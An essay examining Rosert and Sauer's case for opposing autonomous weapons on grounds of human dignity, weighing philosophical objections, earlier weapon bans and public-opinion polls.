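# Rosert and Sauer's human-dignity strategy for prohibiting autonomous weapons

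## What Rosert and Sauer proposed, and why

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. States have discussed since 2014 whether to prohibit or restrict them, and a coalition of non-governmental organisations has pressed for a treaty. Opponents' most prominent argument was that a machine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, a short article published in the journal *Global Policy* in September 2019, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists at German universities, advised opponents to lead with human dignity instead. They argued that a human being should always make the decision to kill, whether the victim is a soldier or a civilian and however accurate the machine.

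Rosert and Sauer argue that dignity is a better moral reason to reject autonomous weapons than the danger to civilians, and that it makes for a more effective campaign. Either claim could be true without the other, because an argument's soundness doesn't determine whether it persuades the public.

### The weapons, the treaty and the campaign

An autonomous weapon is defined by its functions, whatever kind of machine it is. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, divides an attack into steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it and engaging it with force. Many weapons already do some of this alone. For example, a drone that flies between waypoints by satellite navigation performs part of the finding. An autonomous weapon completes the whole sequence alone, including selection and engagement, which the International Committee of the Red Cross calls the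 "critical functions".

By that standard a few autonomous weapons already exist. Sauer's best example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which stays over an area for a long time and waits for targets to appear. It homes in on radar signals, and no person chooses the particular radar it destroys. Patriot missile defences, which can fire without human input, come close to the definition. Rosert and Sauer say that people worry about autonomous targeting spreading to many more weapons and to offensive uses, not about these legacy systems. Human Rights Watch, on its *Killer Robots* page, similarly distinguishes older systems that operate within narrow limits of time, place and environment from newer ones that would operate outside those limits.

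States hold their talks on autonomous weapons under a Geneva treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They adopted it in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The treaty has a framework agreement and separate protocols on particular weapons, and UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties. In 2017, after three years of informal meetings, the parties handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. The parties traditionally decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up the rest. They have yet to agree on a treaty, and in November 2026 they extended the talks to 2028, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*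 (2026).

Outside the formal talks, the main force for a treaty is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It formed in October 2012, went public in 2013 and now has more than 300 member organisations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page. Human Rights Watch coordinated it in its early years. Another member, the British organisation Article 36, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which has since become central to much of the diplomacy. It means that people must keep real, informed control over selecting and attacking targets. According to Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, an operator needs enough information about the target, enough control over the weapon and the ability to assess its effects, so mindlessly pressing a button whenever a screen prompts them is not enough.

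Rosert and Sauer know this movement well. Rosert, at Universität Hamburg and the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy, studies how international norms emerge, mostly in the laws of war and in arms control. Sauer works on military technology at Bundeswehr University Munich, a university of the German armed forces. He also belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an academic network that co-founded the campaign, and the 2019 article discloses his membership in a note. The article is therefore partly an insider's advice on how the campaign can win. Its moral argument should be judged on its merits, whoever makes it, but its forecasts about what will persuade governments and voters need outside evidence.

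### How "indiscriminate" became the leading charge

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how wars are fought, regardless of who started them. Under the principle of distinction, one of its central rules, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, not civilians. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

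The rule applies to weapons as well as attacks. Rosert and Sauer list three ways a weapon can count as indiscriminate. It may be impossible to aim at a specific military object. Its effects may spread beyond that object, during use or afterwards. Or armies may typically fire it without aiming at anything specific, even though they could aim it.

Campaigners had already won two treaties by making this charge. The campaign against anti-personnel landmines presented them as weapons that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and in 1997 it won the first complete ban on a conventional weapon. Opponents of cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over an area, then pointed out that the unexploded ones kill civilians long after a war, much as mines do. They won a ban in 2008. In their later article, *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), Rosert and Sauer describe these campaigns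 with two terms from research on international norms. Framing means presenting an issue through chosen features so that an audience sees it in a particular way. Grafting means tying a new demand to a norm that people already accept.

Both techniques help stigmatize a weapon, making it seem so unacceptable that using it damages a state's reputation, even if the state hasn't signed a treaty banning it. Rosert and Sauer credit the landmine treaty, for example, with a "social power" that leads even governments that haven't joined it to comply. After 2008, anyone starting a campaign against a new weapon had good reason to copy this method.

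On Rosert and Sauer's account, the copying began early. When Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2011, it mainly asked whether they were "inherently indiscriminate". In its 2012 report, it called distinction arguably the bedrock principle of IHL and found that fully autonomous weapons could not abide by it. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, stressed distinction and proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military gain. In 2019 the campaign still warned on its website of tragic mistakes that would shift more of the burden of war onto civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Growing international movement against killer robots* (2017), which Rosert and Sauer do not quote, fits the pattern, ranking the weapons as the "number one future threat to civilians".

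The charge had substance, because civilian status is loosely defined in law and depends heavily on context. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. Judging which requires an understanding of the social situation, and Rosert and Sauer thought neither existing nor foreseeable software had that understanding.

Rosert and Sauer's evidence that this charge displaced the others is weaker. They offer quotations but no count of how often each argument appeared, and some of the quotations support the claim only loosely. The founding statement of the robot arms control committee, which they cite, mentions dangers to peace and international security before it mentions civilians. The campaign's leading figures had not neglected dignity either. In *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch was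 already calling the delegation of life-and-death decisions to machines an attack on human dignity, as well as raising doubts about IHL. The quotations therefore support only the claim that the campaign emphasized this charge more than the others, but that is enough for Rosert and Sauer's argument.

### Two reasons to demote it

The strategic reason is that the charge depends on a prediction about technology. If engineers build a machine that identifies civilians as reliably as a human commander does, the charge no longer holds. Rosert and Sauer think this is unlikely but possible. They think the possibility already hurts the campaign for a ban, because opponents invoke it and draw campaigners into "rather pointless" disputes about hypothetical machines. Opponents also argue that machines could hold their fire longer than soldiers and follow IHL more strictly, because they feel no fear or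 stress and have no instinct for self-preservation.

A second strategic danger does not depend on technical progress. If the objection to autonomous weapons is that they endanger civilians, governments can respond by confining them to places without civilians, where even weapons with crude sensors would not hit any. Rosert and Sauer mention the high seas and "kill boxes", which are areas marked out in advance in which a weapon may fire. Governments could therefore use a campaign's main argument for a comprehensive ban to justify permitted zones instead. This seems to me the more pressing of the two strategic dangers, since a government could propose such zones today.

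The dignity argument applies only to the killing of people, wherever it happens, so it gives no reason to forbid a machine from shooting down missiles. Sauer accepts this in his 2021 article, where he says that autonomous fire at incoming munitions raises no humanitarian concern. The Harpy is a harder case because it targets radars, which may have crews working beside them. The 2019 article does not settle whether the machine has then decided to kill the crew.

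The normative reason is that an objection based on the principle of distinction does not protect soldiers, because the principle only separates people who may be attacked from those who may not. Rosert and Sauer conclude that overemphasizing this objection implies that attacking combatants with autonomous weapons is acceptable as long as civilians are unharmed. They reject that implication because combatants have human dignity too. They argue that a machine has no conception of what taking a life means and reduces its victim to "a data point". They compare this with Article 1 of Germany's constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable and which they read as forbidding the treatment of people as objects or as means to an end. On this view, delegating the decision to kill to a machine is wrong in itself, whether the victim is a civilian or a combatant.

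The implication is logically weak, because someone who objects that a weapon kills civilians has not approved of its killing soldiers. The point works better as one about public argument. When a campaign leads with a single charge, an opponent who answers it can present the whole matter as settled, and people stop discussing the soldiers.

### A weapon that never errs

An imaginary case shows how the two arguments differ. Suppose that in wartime an unmanned vessel patrols a remote stretch of ocean. It attacks only enemy sailors aboard enemy warships, and it never makes a mistake. It must spare fishing crews and also fighters who can no longer defend themselves or who give up, because IHL protects them too. Article 36 lists these fighters as the shipwrecked, the wounded, the sick and those who clearly express an intention to surrender. The vessel must hold its fire when a sailor is in the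 water or a warship surrenders.

The distinction argument does not count against this vessel, because its operators can and do confine its attacks and their effects to military targets. The argument may even count in the vessel's favour. If a crewed patrol ship doing the same job hit a fishing boat once in every 200 attacks, anyone concerned only about civilians should prefer the unmanned vessel.

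The vessel remains unacceptable under the dignity argument because each sailor dies when software matches sensor readings to a description of a target, and no person decides on that death. This objection would hold even if the machine's accuracy rose from 90% to 100%. It would fall away if an officer with enough information and time had to judge each attack before it went ahead, although the same sailors might die. Critics ask why it should matter to the dead who made the decision, and Rosert and Sauer reply that it matters both to the person dying and to the society that kills.

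The case shows that the first argument depends on error rates and the dignity argument on who makes the decision, but it doesn't prove the dignity argument right. Other objections also remain, since two such vessels from opposing navies could still start a battle that neither government wanted. Rosert and Sauer list escalation and arms races among the reasons for a ban.

In 2019 Rosert and Sauer called delegating the decision to kill unacceptable "under any circumstances", but two years later Sauer allowed for a possible exception. He imagined a frigate under attack by so many anti-ship missiles, and perhaps also by piloted aircraft, that only autonomous defensive fire could save it. Inadvertently endangering human life in that case, he wrote, could be acceptable in hindsight. The exception is narrow and excludes any deliberate choice to have an algorithm kill. Still, it challenges the dignity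 argument, because it makes the rule less absolute than the 2019 wording and lets the survival of a crew count against the rule.

### What the authors do not claim

Rosert and Sauer are arguing about which arguments against autonomous weapons should come first. They "unequivocally share" the concern for civilians and expect the principle of distinction to stay relevant, probably well into the future. They credit Heyns with raising the dignity argument at the UN in 2013 and cite the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, among others. They favour using "whatever valid argument there is". They leave to other work the questions of how states could secure human control in practice and how anyone could verify it.

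Sauer himself had helped make the legal case a year earlier. He led the group behind *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2018 report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation that takes up distinction and accountability before dignity. In it, Amoroso and colleagues concluded that autonomous weapons could not comply with IHL "for at least the foreseeable future". Rosert and Sauer wanted the campaign to stop depending on the legal objection because, as that qualification shows, it might one day cease to apply, whereas the objection from dignity would not.

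## Does killing by machine violate human dignity?

Rosert and Sauer's moral claim is that a machine that kills people treats them as objects. Other opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to dignity but explain the wrong differently, so an objection that defeats one version of the argument may not defeat another.

### Four versions of the argument

The best-known version of the dignity argument draws on Immanuel Kant. He held that people have a worth beyond any price because they can govern their actions by moral principles, so nobody may treat them merely as things. Ariadna Pop's Red Cross blog post, *Autonomous weapons systems: A threat to human dignity?* (2018), quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who argue that programming a robot to kill a human being treats a rational being as an object.

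The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks killing by machine is wrong because nobody makes a meaningful decision to kill. Without such a decision, he writes in a passage that Rosert and Sauer quote, the deaths are "meaningless and arbitrary". According to Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Asaro thinks justice requires a person to consider the evidence, weigh other interpretations and reach an informed opinion. A machine could pick its targets perfectly and still not meet that requirement.

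In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) starts from the attacker's attitude. He borrows Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him "as a subject". Killing can meet this standard if the killer acknowledges the enemy as a person who is liable to attack. Sparrow suggests that this relationship between persons seems to be missing when a weapon selects its own target.

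Christof Heyns treated dignity as a matter of human rights. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he called killing by autonomous weapons "death by algorithm". As Sharkey explains his view, such killing infringes the right to life because no human deliberates and nobody is held accountable for mistakes. Heyns held that it also infringes the right to dignity, both of the people targeted and of those in whose name they are killed.

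Rosert and Sauer rely mainly on the Kantian version of the dignity argument. They add Asaro's version when they explain why the manner of death matters, and they use the language of rights when they say machines deny victims recognition "as humans in death". They take from Sparrow the conclusion that delegating the decision to kill is evil in itself, but leave out his reasoning, which is more hesitant than theirs.

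### What a society loses

Rosert and Sauer's second argument concerns the society that does the killing. Democracies already fight wars that place little political or financial burden on most citizens. If no soldier has the killing on their conscience either, they argue, a society has outsourced the moral burden too and may lose touch with democratic and humanitarian norms.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, disputes this in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that few soldiers in a firefight think about what it means to take a life, because they are trying to survive. Some feel the burden afterwards, but he cites studies that found far less post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. He adds that whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon can feel responsible for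 the deaths it causes.

The evidence about drone operators partly supports Rosert and Sauer. If distance already lightens the burden of killing, removing the operator could lighten it further. But the evidence also suggests that the loss began well before autonomous weapons. This second point is a prediction about effects on society, so it needs evidence in a way that the claim about treating people as objects does not. Rosert and Sauer cite research on the political and financial burdens of war, but none that measures the moral burden.

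### Is dignity too vague?

Pop complains that opponents of autonomous weapons use the word "dignity" as a "conversation stopper" without explaining it. She considers two meanings. If dignity is the worth that comes from a person's capacity to make choices, then every weapon that kills attacks it, and autonomous weapons are no different from the rest. If dignity is instead a high rank that all humans share, being killed by something of lower rank might violate it, but then a fatal virus would violate it too, which seems absurd. She advises negotiators to drop the term until people agree on its meaning.

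The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher would keep the term "dignity" but use it more narrowly. According to Sharkey, he ties it to a short list of individual rights, such as freedom from severe humiliation and a minimum of relief from suffering. He thinks autonomous weapons mainly threaten the dignity of civilians, who may live in dread of them and cannot leave. Soldiers, he says, know what war involves and may be able to opt out. This view is awkward for Rosert and Sauer, who chose dignity partly because it protects soldiers. But Birnbacher's reasoning does not cover conscripts, and volunteers who accept the risk of death have not necessarily accepted every way of being killed.

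A related worry is that dignity means different things in different cultures. In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), an essay for The Strategy Bridge, the ethicist Deane-Peter Baker calls the concept distinctly Western and individualistic. He notes that China's written submissions to the UN experts repeated essentially all of the Red Cross's objections except the one about dignity. But Heyns built his 2017 argument on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, so the appeal to dignity is not only Western.

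Rosert and Sauer reply that proportionality, unnecessary suffering and civilian status are also vague but central to IHL, which shows that a vague concept can still be useful. However, lawyers have worked out ways to apply those concepts. Sharkey describes a three-part Red Cross test for when a civilian becomes a lawful target: the person's actions must do enough harm, cause it directly, and support one side against another. There is no comparable agreed test for whether a weapon violates dignity.

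### Does it matter to the dead?

The bluntest objection is that a soldier killed by a machine is just as dead as one killed by a person. Baker adds that the violation will often be invisible, because a soldier hit by a missile may not know whether a person or a program selected him as a target.

Sparrow's discussion of corpses offers a better reply than Rosert and Sauer's to the objection that a soldier may not know what killed him. Mutilating a dead enemy is a war crime, although the victim feels nothing. It is wrong because it expresses contempt for his humanity. If contempt can wrong someone who can no longer experience anything, a soldier's ignorance of what killed him doesn't rule out that he was wronged. But the example shows only that such a wrong is possible, not that using an autonomous weapon expresses contempt when using other weapons does not.

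### A sniper, a shell and a drone

Suppose a soldier is eating lunch in a grove behind the front line. In one case, a sniper watches him through a scope and shoots him. In another, gunners 15 kilometres away shell the grove because a scout saw troops there. In a third, an officer releases a drone in the morning to search 20 square kilometres for enemy soldiers. At lunchtime, its software matches the man to that description and the drone fires. In each case, he is a lawful target and dies instantly.

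Suppose a soldier could be killed by a sniper, an artillery shell or an autonomous drone. Only the sniper sees him and could hold fire if he raised his hands. The gunners know nothing about him, and their shell would also kill a medic standing next to him. The drone's software at least detects him individually and checks whether he fits a target description. If dignity required an attacker to recognise each victim, the shell would be worse than the drone, yet armies have long used artillery without much objection on these grounds.

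Heller gives many similar examples. Soldiers lay down barrage fire to fill an area, or fire at a suspected position to see whether anyone moves. Since the 1960s, navies have had the Mark 46, a torpedo that homes in on any submarine within range. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR sea mine could distinguish Soviet submarines from friendly ones by sound and automatically attack the Soviet ones. Heller argues that an autonomous weapon likewise makes no decisions and only carries out targeting rules that people gave it. In his view, the officer who released the drone has decided to kill.

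Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic defend the dignity argument against him in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). They say that a soldier who fires at an area still understands what a human target is and what killing one means, while a machine understands neither. But the officer who releases the drone understands both as well as the gunners do, so this reply does not yet distinguish the drone from the shell.

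The two attacks differ in how much each attacker decided. The gunners chose a place and a moment, while the officer chose a type of person, a large area and several hours, and left software to determine who would die, where and when. Nobody judged whether the description fitted this man. The difference is real, but it is a matter of degree. If the officer had released the drone over the same grove for only two minutes, the case would be much closer to that of the shell. The comparison therefore supports strict limits on what an operator may leave undecided better than it supports a sharp line between autonomous weapons and all others.

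Sparrow accepts much of this. He grants that an autonomous weapon may be a tool, and that the officer who launches it may stand in the same relation to its victims as someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. He then argues from convention. What counts as degrading treatment of a prisoner depends partly on what people regard as degrading, and he thinks most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person "like vermin". This would hold even if the robot fired the same missile as a crewed helicopter, because the officer has chosen the robot as the weapon.

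This makes the argument harder to refute but less permanent. Better technology could not make it obsolete, but familiarity with the weapons might, if the disrespect depends on shared attitudes. Sparrow would answer that the duty to respect an enemy remains even when customs change. But his version ties the moral claim to public feeling, so it is not fully independent of the claim about campaigning.

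### What if the machine saves lives?

The dignity argument is hardest to defend when people would die because a government followed it. Suppose soldiers capturing a town would kill 30 civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill ten. A strict ban on the machines would result in 20 more deaths. Heller thinks this is decisive. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he says that a state should have to show, for each kind of combat, that a machine would comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers do. He expects machines to meet that standard fairly soon at sea and in the air, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

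Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that dignity can require the use of autonomous weapons. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position to prevent mass atrocities. She could send soldiers who would probably respect the law, or autonomous weapons that would spare civilians even more reliably. Kahn says she must use the weapons. He grants that using them may express contempt for enemy soldiers, but he considers this less serious than "basic" violations, which destroy people's ability to direct their own lives. In his view, failing to protect civilians as well as possible is most likely a basic violation. He admits that he states this ranking "rather dogmatically", and Rosert and Sauer could reject it. They would then have to explain why avoiding contempt for soldiers who will be killed either way matters more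 than saving civilians' lives.

In one reply, Schwarz and Renic dispute Heller's facts, tracing some of his evidence to company publicity. A figure of nearly 95% for detecting weapons came from a promotional video for a scanner meant for places such as shopping malls. They argue that such results are little guide to performance on a battlefield, where enemies hide and interfere with sensors. Heller accepts the warning about company claims but answers that soldiers are biased and frightened, and that armies can improve machines more easily than people. Schwarz and Renic have shown that his evidence was thin, but not that machines will stay worse than soldiers. A dignity argument that depended on machines staying worse would also have the weakness that Rosert and Sauer wanted to avoid.

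Sharkey suggests that if a machine's sensors identify civilians better than a soldier can, the machine can pass that information to a commander, who then decides whether to attack. This would keep much of the gain in accuracy without delegating the decision. It works less well when the machine and commander cannot communicate. Sparrow points out that submarines must stay silent before and during combat, and that an enemy would probably attack military satellites early in a major war.

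Human approval can also become a formality. Schwarz and Renic cite a targeting system whose users may authorise as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Someone working at that pace is hardly deliberating in the way Asaro has in mind.

The remaining option is to put dignity above the number of lives saved, and German law offers a precedent of sorts. In *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, Patrick Lin (2015) describes a 2006 ruling that struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The court objected partly because the law treated the passengers as objects whose deaths could save a larger number of people on the ground. But the passengers were innocent, whereas IHL allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants. The law was also objectionable even though humans would have given the order and fired. The ruling therefore supports taking dignity seriously,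 but not the claim that a machine's involvement violates it.

Rosert and Sauer describe dignity as more resilient to arguments about consequences. They do not say how many civilian deaths their rule would have to cause before it should be dropped. Anyone who thinks that number is low should treat the dignity argument as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but not as grounds for an absolute ban.

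### Legal duties that better sensors may not meet

Even a machine that could reliably tell soldiers from civilians would not meet every requirement of IHL. Attackers must also respect proportionality and take precautions to verify targets and limit harm to civilians.

Sharkey reports that the proportionality problem has an easy part and a hard part. Suppose an enemy command post stands next to a school. The easy part is calculating which bomb would kill the fewest children, which software might be able to do. The hard part is deciding whether destroying the post justifies any attack. A sharper camera would not help software judge the factors that Sparrow says this decision depends on, which include the value of the target, the alternatives and the chance of another opportunity.

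Heller replies that IHL mostly has a "machine logic" that soldiers can follow because it relies on visible signs, such as a uniform, a white flag or raised hands. He concedes that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. His examples make distinction look easier to automate than many critics assume. But they do not help with the command post, because no visible sign shows how many children's lives it is worth.

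The legal case is therefore more durable than Rosert and Sauer's argument suggests. It could still weaken if machines came to judge proportionality as well as experienced commanders do. Opponents would then have to argue that the law requires a person to make the judgement, however good the machine's answer. Asaro already argues this, which makes the legal argument nearly the same as his version of the dignity argument. Proportionality also cannot support the legal case where no civilians are present, as with the patrol vessel on the remote ocean, because there is no civilian harm to weigh.

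### The Martens Clause

Some campaigners bring dignity into the law through the Martens Clause, which says that where no treaty rule applies, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. In *Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, Bonnie Docherty (2018) argued to the UN experts on behalf of Human Rights Watch that humanity requires respect for life and dignity, and that a machine choosing targets by algorithm cannot show that respect. She cited statements by governments, scientists and religious leaders as evidence of public conscience, and concluded that states should negotiate a new treaty.

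Rosert and Sauer call this a worthwhile effort but would not lead with it. The clause is itself controversial, so invoking it "once again invites legal dispute" and suggests that dignity matters only after someone has translated it into law. Lin gives their worry some support, since he finds the clause perhaps even more elusive than dignity and warns that public attitudes can be uninformed or unethical.

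Rosert and Sauer are right that campaigners don't need the Martens Clause to justify a treaty. States can make new law for moral reasons without first proving that existing law supports them. But the clause appears in the preamble of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so it gives diplomats in Geneva a reason to discuss dignity under a treaty otherwise concerned with international humanitarian law. Leaving it out would avoid a dispute over the clause but make it more likely that states will dispute whether dignity belongs in those talks at all.

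### Weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at objects

The dignity argument covers only the killing of people, so it may not justify the comprehensive ban that Rosert and Sauer want. Ozlem Ulgen's Kantian case in *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2016) deals mainly with lethal attacks on humans and sets aside targets such as infrastructure.

Sparrow thinks machines could most reliably identify ships, tanks, self-propelled artillery and aircraft within a defined area. These are therefore among the most likely targets of autonomous weapons, and most of them have crews. A weapon that recognises a tank by its shape kills the crew because they are inside, without classifying them as targets or even detecting them.

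Rosert and Sauer could respond by confining the argument to weapons that identify people as targets, much as the Red Cross has since done in proposing to ban autonomous weapons that target people. That rule would be clear, but it would leave governments free to automate attacks on crewed tanks and warships. Rosert and Sauer could instead extend the argument to any autonomous attack likely to kill someone. That would fit their statement that humans should always make life-and-death decisions, but they would then also have to condemn homing torpedoes and the CAPTOR mine, which navies adopted decades ago.

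Neither response covers weapons that destroy only equipment or buildings, so opponents who want to ban those too need a different argument. Sharkey reports one from Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who think autonomous weapons would destabilise international relations even if they never targeted a person.

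## Would the dignity argument win more support? Earlier weapon bans and public opinion

In their 2020 article, Rosert and Sauer predict that if campaigners lead with ethics, the public will be more likely to "react viscerally" and reject autonomous weapons more sharply. The article compares the campaign with two earlier ones that succeeded, and this comparison is one way to check the prediction. Polls and experiments test it more directly.

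### Two campaigns that won

Rosert and Sauer look at the earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. They compare how campaigners described each weapon, which organisations and governments the campaigners won over or pressured, and where the negotiations took place. Rosert and Sauer say a good description is simple, concrete and emotional, and can be linked to an existing norm.

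The ban on blinding lasers is the nearest precedent for the dignity argument, because it protects soldiers. States adopted it in 1995 as a protocol to the CCW, before armies widely used the weapons. It rests on the rule against unnecessary suffering, and Rosert and Sauer call it the only contemporary weapons ban that does. The Red Cross did most of the persuading. It held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 and made little attempt to mobilize the public. Some people thought blinding an enemy was better than killing him, but supporters of a ban answered that sudden, incurable blindness was an exceptionally cruel injury that anybody could imagine. The United States, which had opposed a ban, became one of its leading supporters.

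The ban on blinding lasers is encouraging for Rosert and Sauer. Governments agreed that some ways of harming soldiers are unacceptable even if the alternative might be to kill them, and the dignity argument needs a similar concession. But lasers were horrifying because of the particular injury they caused, whereas a soldier killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a remote pilot. The ban was also narrow. France and Germany wanted to forbid blinding as a method of warfare, while the United States and Britain wanted to forbid only weapons designed to blind permanently. The American view prevailed, so lasers that blind someone by accident stayed legal.

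Landmines were harder to ban because most armies considered them lawful, defensive and useful. Campaigners published data from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs. Rosert and Sauer note that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". More than a thousand organisations joined, Princess Diana publicly supported the campaign, and Canada took the lead among governments. When the CCW's parties settled for tighter rules instead of a ban, the ban's supporters left and negotiated their own treaty in 14 months. Those negotiations allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority and gave full voting rights only to states that backed the goal of a ban.

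One detail of the landmine ban counts against Rosert and Sauer's advice. The CCW's rules distinguished "dumb" mines from "smart" ones, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. This gave governments a technical answer to the charge that mines kill indiscriminately, but the campaign still won a complete ban with that charge. The same charge might still be effective against autonomous weapons after their software improves, if by then the weapons had killed many civilians and people had seen the pictures.

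Rosert and Sauer compare the campaigns against lasers and mines, which both succeeded without leading with dignity. They do not examine a failed campaign in the same detail, so they cannot tell which features made the difference. They admit that their method cannot rank the factors or identify a combination that guarantees success. But they say it confirms that the factors are necessary, which seems too strong because the laser ban succeeded without a mass campaign. The comparison is better at showing where autonomous weapons differ from lasers and mines.

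### What autonomous weapons lack

Autonomous weapons are harder to recognise than landmines because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and operators can use for some tasks and not others. An autonomous drone may look the same as a remotely controlled one. Autonomous weapons also cause no typical injury, and in 2020 there were no photographs of victims. The phrase "killer robots" gives journalists a vivid image, but it also makes the subject sound like science fiction, which helps governments that want to call the talks premature.

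The campaign also had too few governments behind it. In 2020, 30 of the CCW's parties supported a ban. According to Rosert and Sauer, a new norm starts to spread quickly once about a third of all states back it, including influential ones. Norway had led on cluster munitions and Canada on landmines, but both were fairly quiet about autonomous weapons.

Rosert and Sauer recommend arguing from dignity, writing a duty of human control into IHL instead of banning a category of weapon, and pressing the CCW's parties to vote by majority instead of taking the talks elsewhere.

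The duty of human control addresses the lack of a clear weapon category. Lawyers would ask whether people kept enough control over a weapon, whatever its type, so they would not have to decide which machines count as killer robots. The required control could also vary with the situation. Sauer thinks a frigate's defences could fire on their own at incoming missiles for short periods at sea, while a tank crew in a city should have to trigger every shell.

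A duty may be harder to campaign for than a ban. In *Too Brutal for War* (2026), Stephen Herzog describes an experiment in which Americans judged military strikes that varied in expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon. Casualties mattered most, but people also relied heavily on quick judgements about the type of weapon. A campaign that doesn't target a type of weapon loses some of that reaction. Rosert and Sauer know that stigma depends on a clear line between good and bad weapons, but they think nobody can draw one for autonomous weapons.

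Human Rights Watch (2019) drew the opposite lesson from the same history about where to negotiate. It cited landmines and cluster munitions, where talks outside the CCW produced treaties that save lives. Rosert and Sauer answer that those campaigns had more governments behind them, or clearer signs of momentum, when they left the CCW. They point out that the CCW's text does not strictly require consensus, so its parties could vote. But a vote could not oblige the losing side to join the resulting treaty. China, India and Russia took no part in the landmine negotiations, and a majority vote in the CCW could likewise leave the main military powers outside the treaty.

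Leading with dignity fills none of these gaps, and it meets only some of Rosert and Sauer's criteria for a message. "A machine should not decide to kill a person" is about as simple as "mines maim civilians", but it is less concrete, because the wrong lies in how an attacker reached a decision, which a photograph cannot show. Grafting the argument onto existing norms is possible but awkward, because dignity is well established in human rights law, whereas the weapon bans that Rosert and Sauer study rest on distinction or unnecessary suffering.

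### What the polls measure

Most poll respondents dislike autonomous weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that about 55% of American adults opposed them. She explained in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, that she had prompted respondents to think about future autonomous weapons rather than drones. Rosert and Sauer's 2019 article cites her poll and a 2018 German poll in which 71% were opposed.

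The broadest poll they cite is one that Ipsos conducted for Human Rights Watch. In *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Ipsos reported that, of 18,795 people surveyed, 61% opposed using the weapons in war and 22% supported it. Opinion varied a good deal between countries. In the United States 52% were opposed and 24% in favour, Israelis were evenly split with 41% on each side, and in India supporters outnumbered opponents by 50% to 37%.

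Ipsos told people that the weapons, unlike current drones, would select and attack targets without human intervention. The part of the question that Ipsos reproduces contains no information about how accurate the weapons would be or what an army would use instead. Someone who dislikes all weapons could answer "oppose" without objecting to autonomous ones in particular.

A later Ipsos survey, from 2020, is Rosert and Sauer's best evidence because it asked opponents of autonomous weapons for their reasons. The most common reason, given by about 66%, was that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, while 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable and only 42% worried about technical failures. Opponents could evidently give several reasons, since the shares add up to more than 100%.

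The phrase "cross a moral line" is broad, though. Someone may think it immoral to use a machine because it will kill the wrong people, and that objection would weaken if the machine improved. In *Morally opposed*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) distinguish between having a moral conviction about a weapon and objecting to the weapon itself rather than its results. Using two large American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. So even if most people have moral objections, most might not accept the dignity argument.

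The newest poll is less favourable to the campaign. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people through Ipsos in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). One was an AI-controlled defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. It received the lowest average rating in every country, but only in Britain did that average fall below the scale's midpoint of 4, at 3.89.

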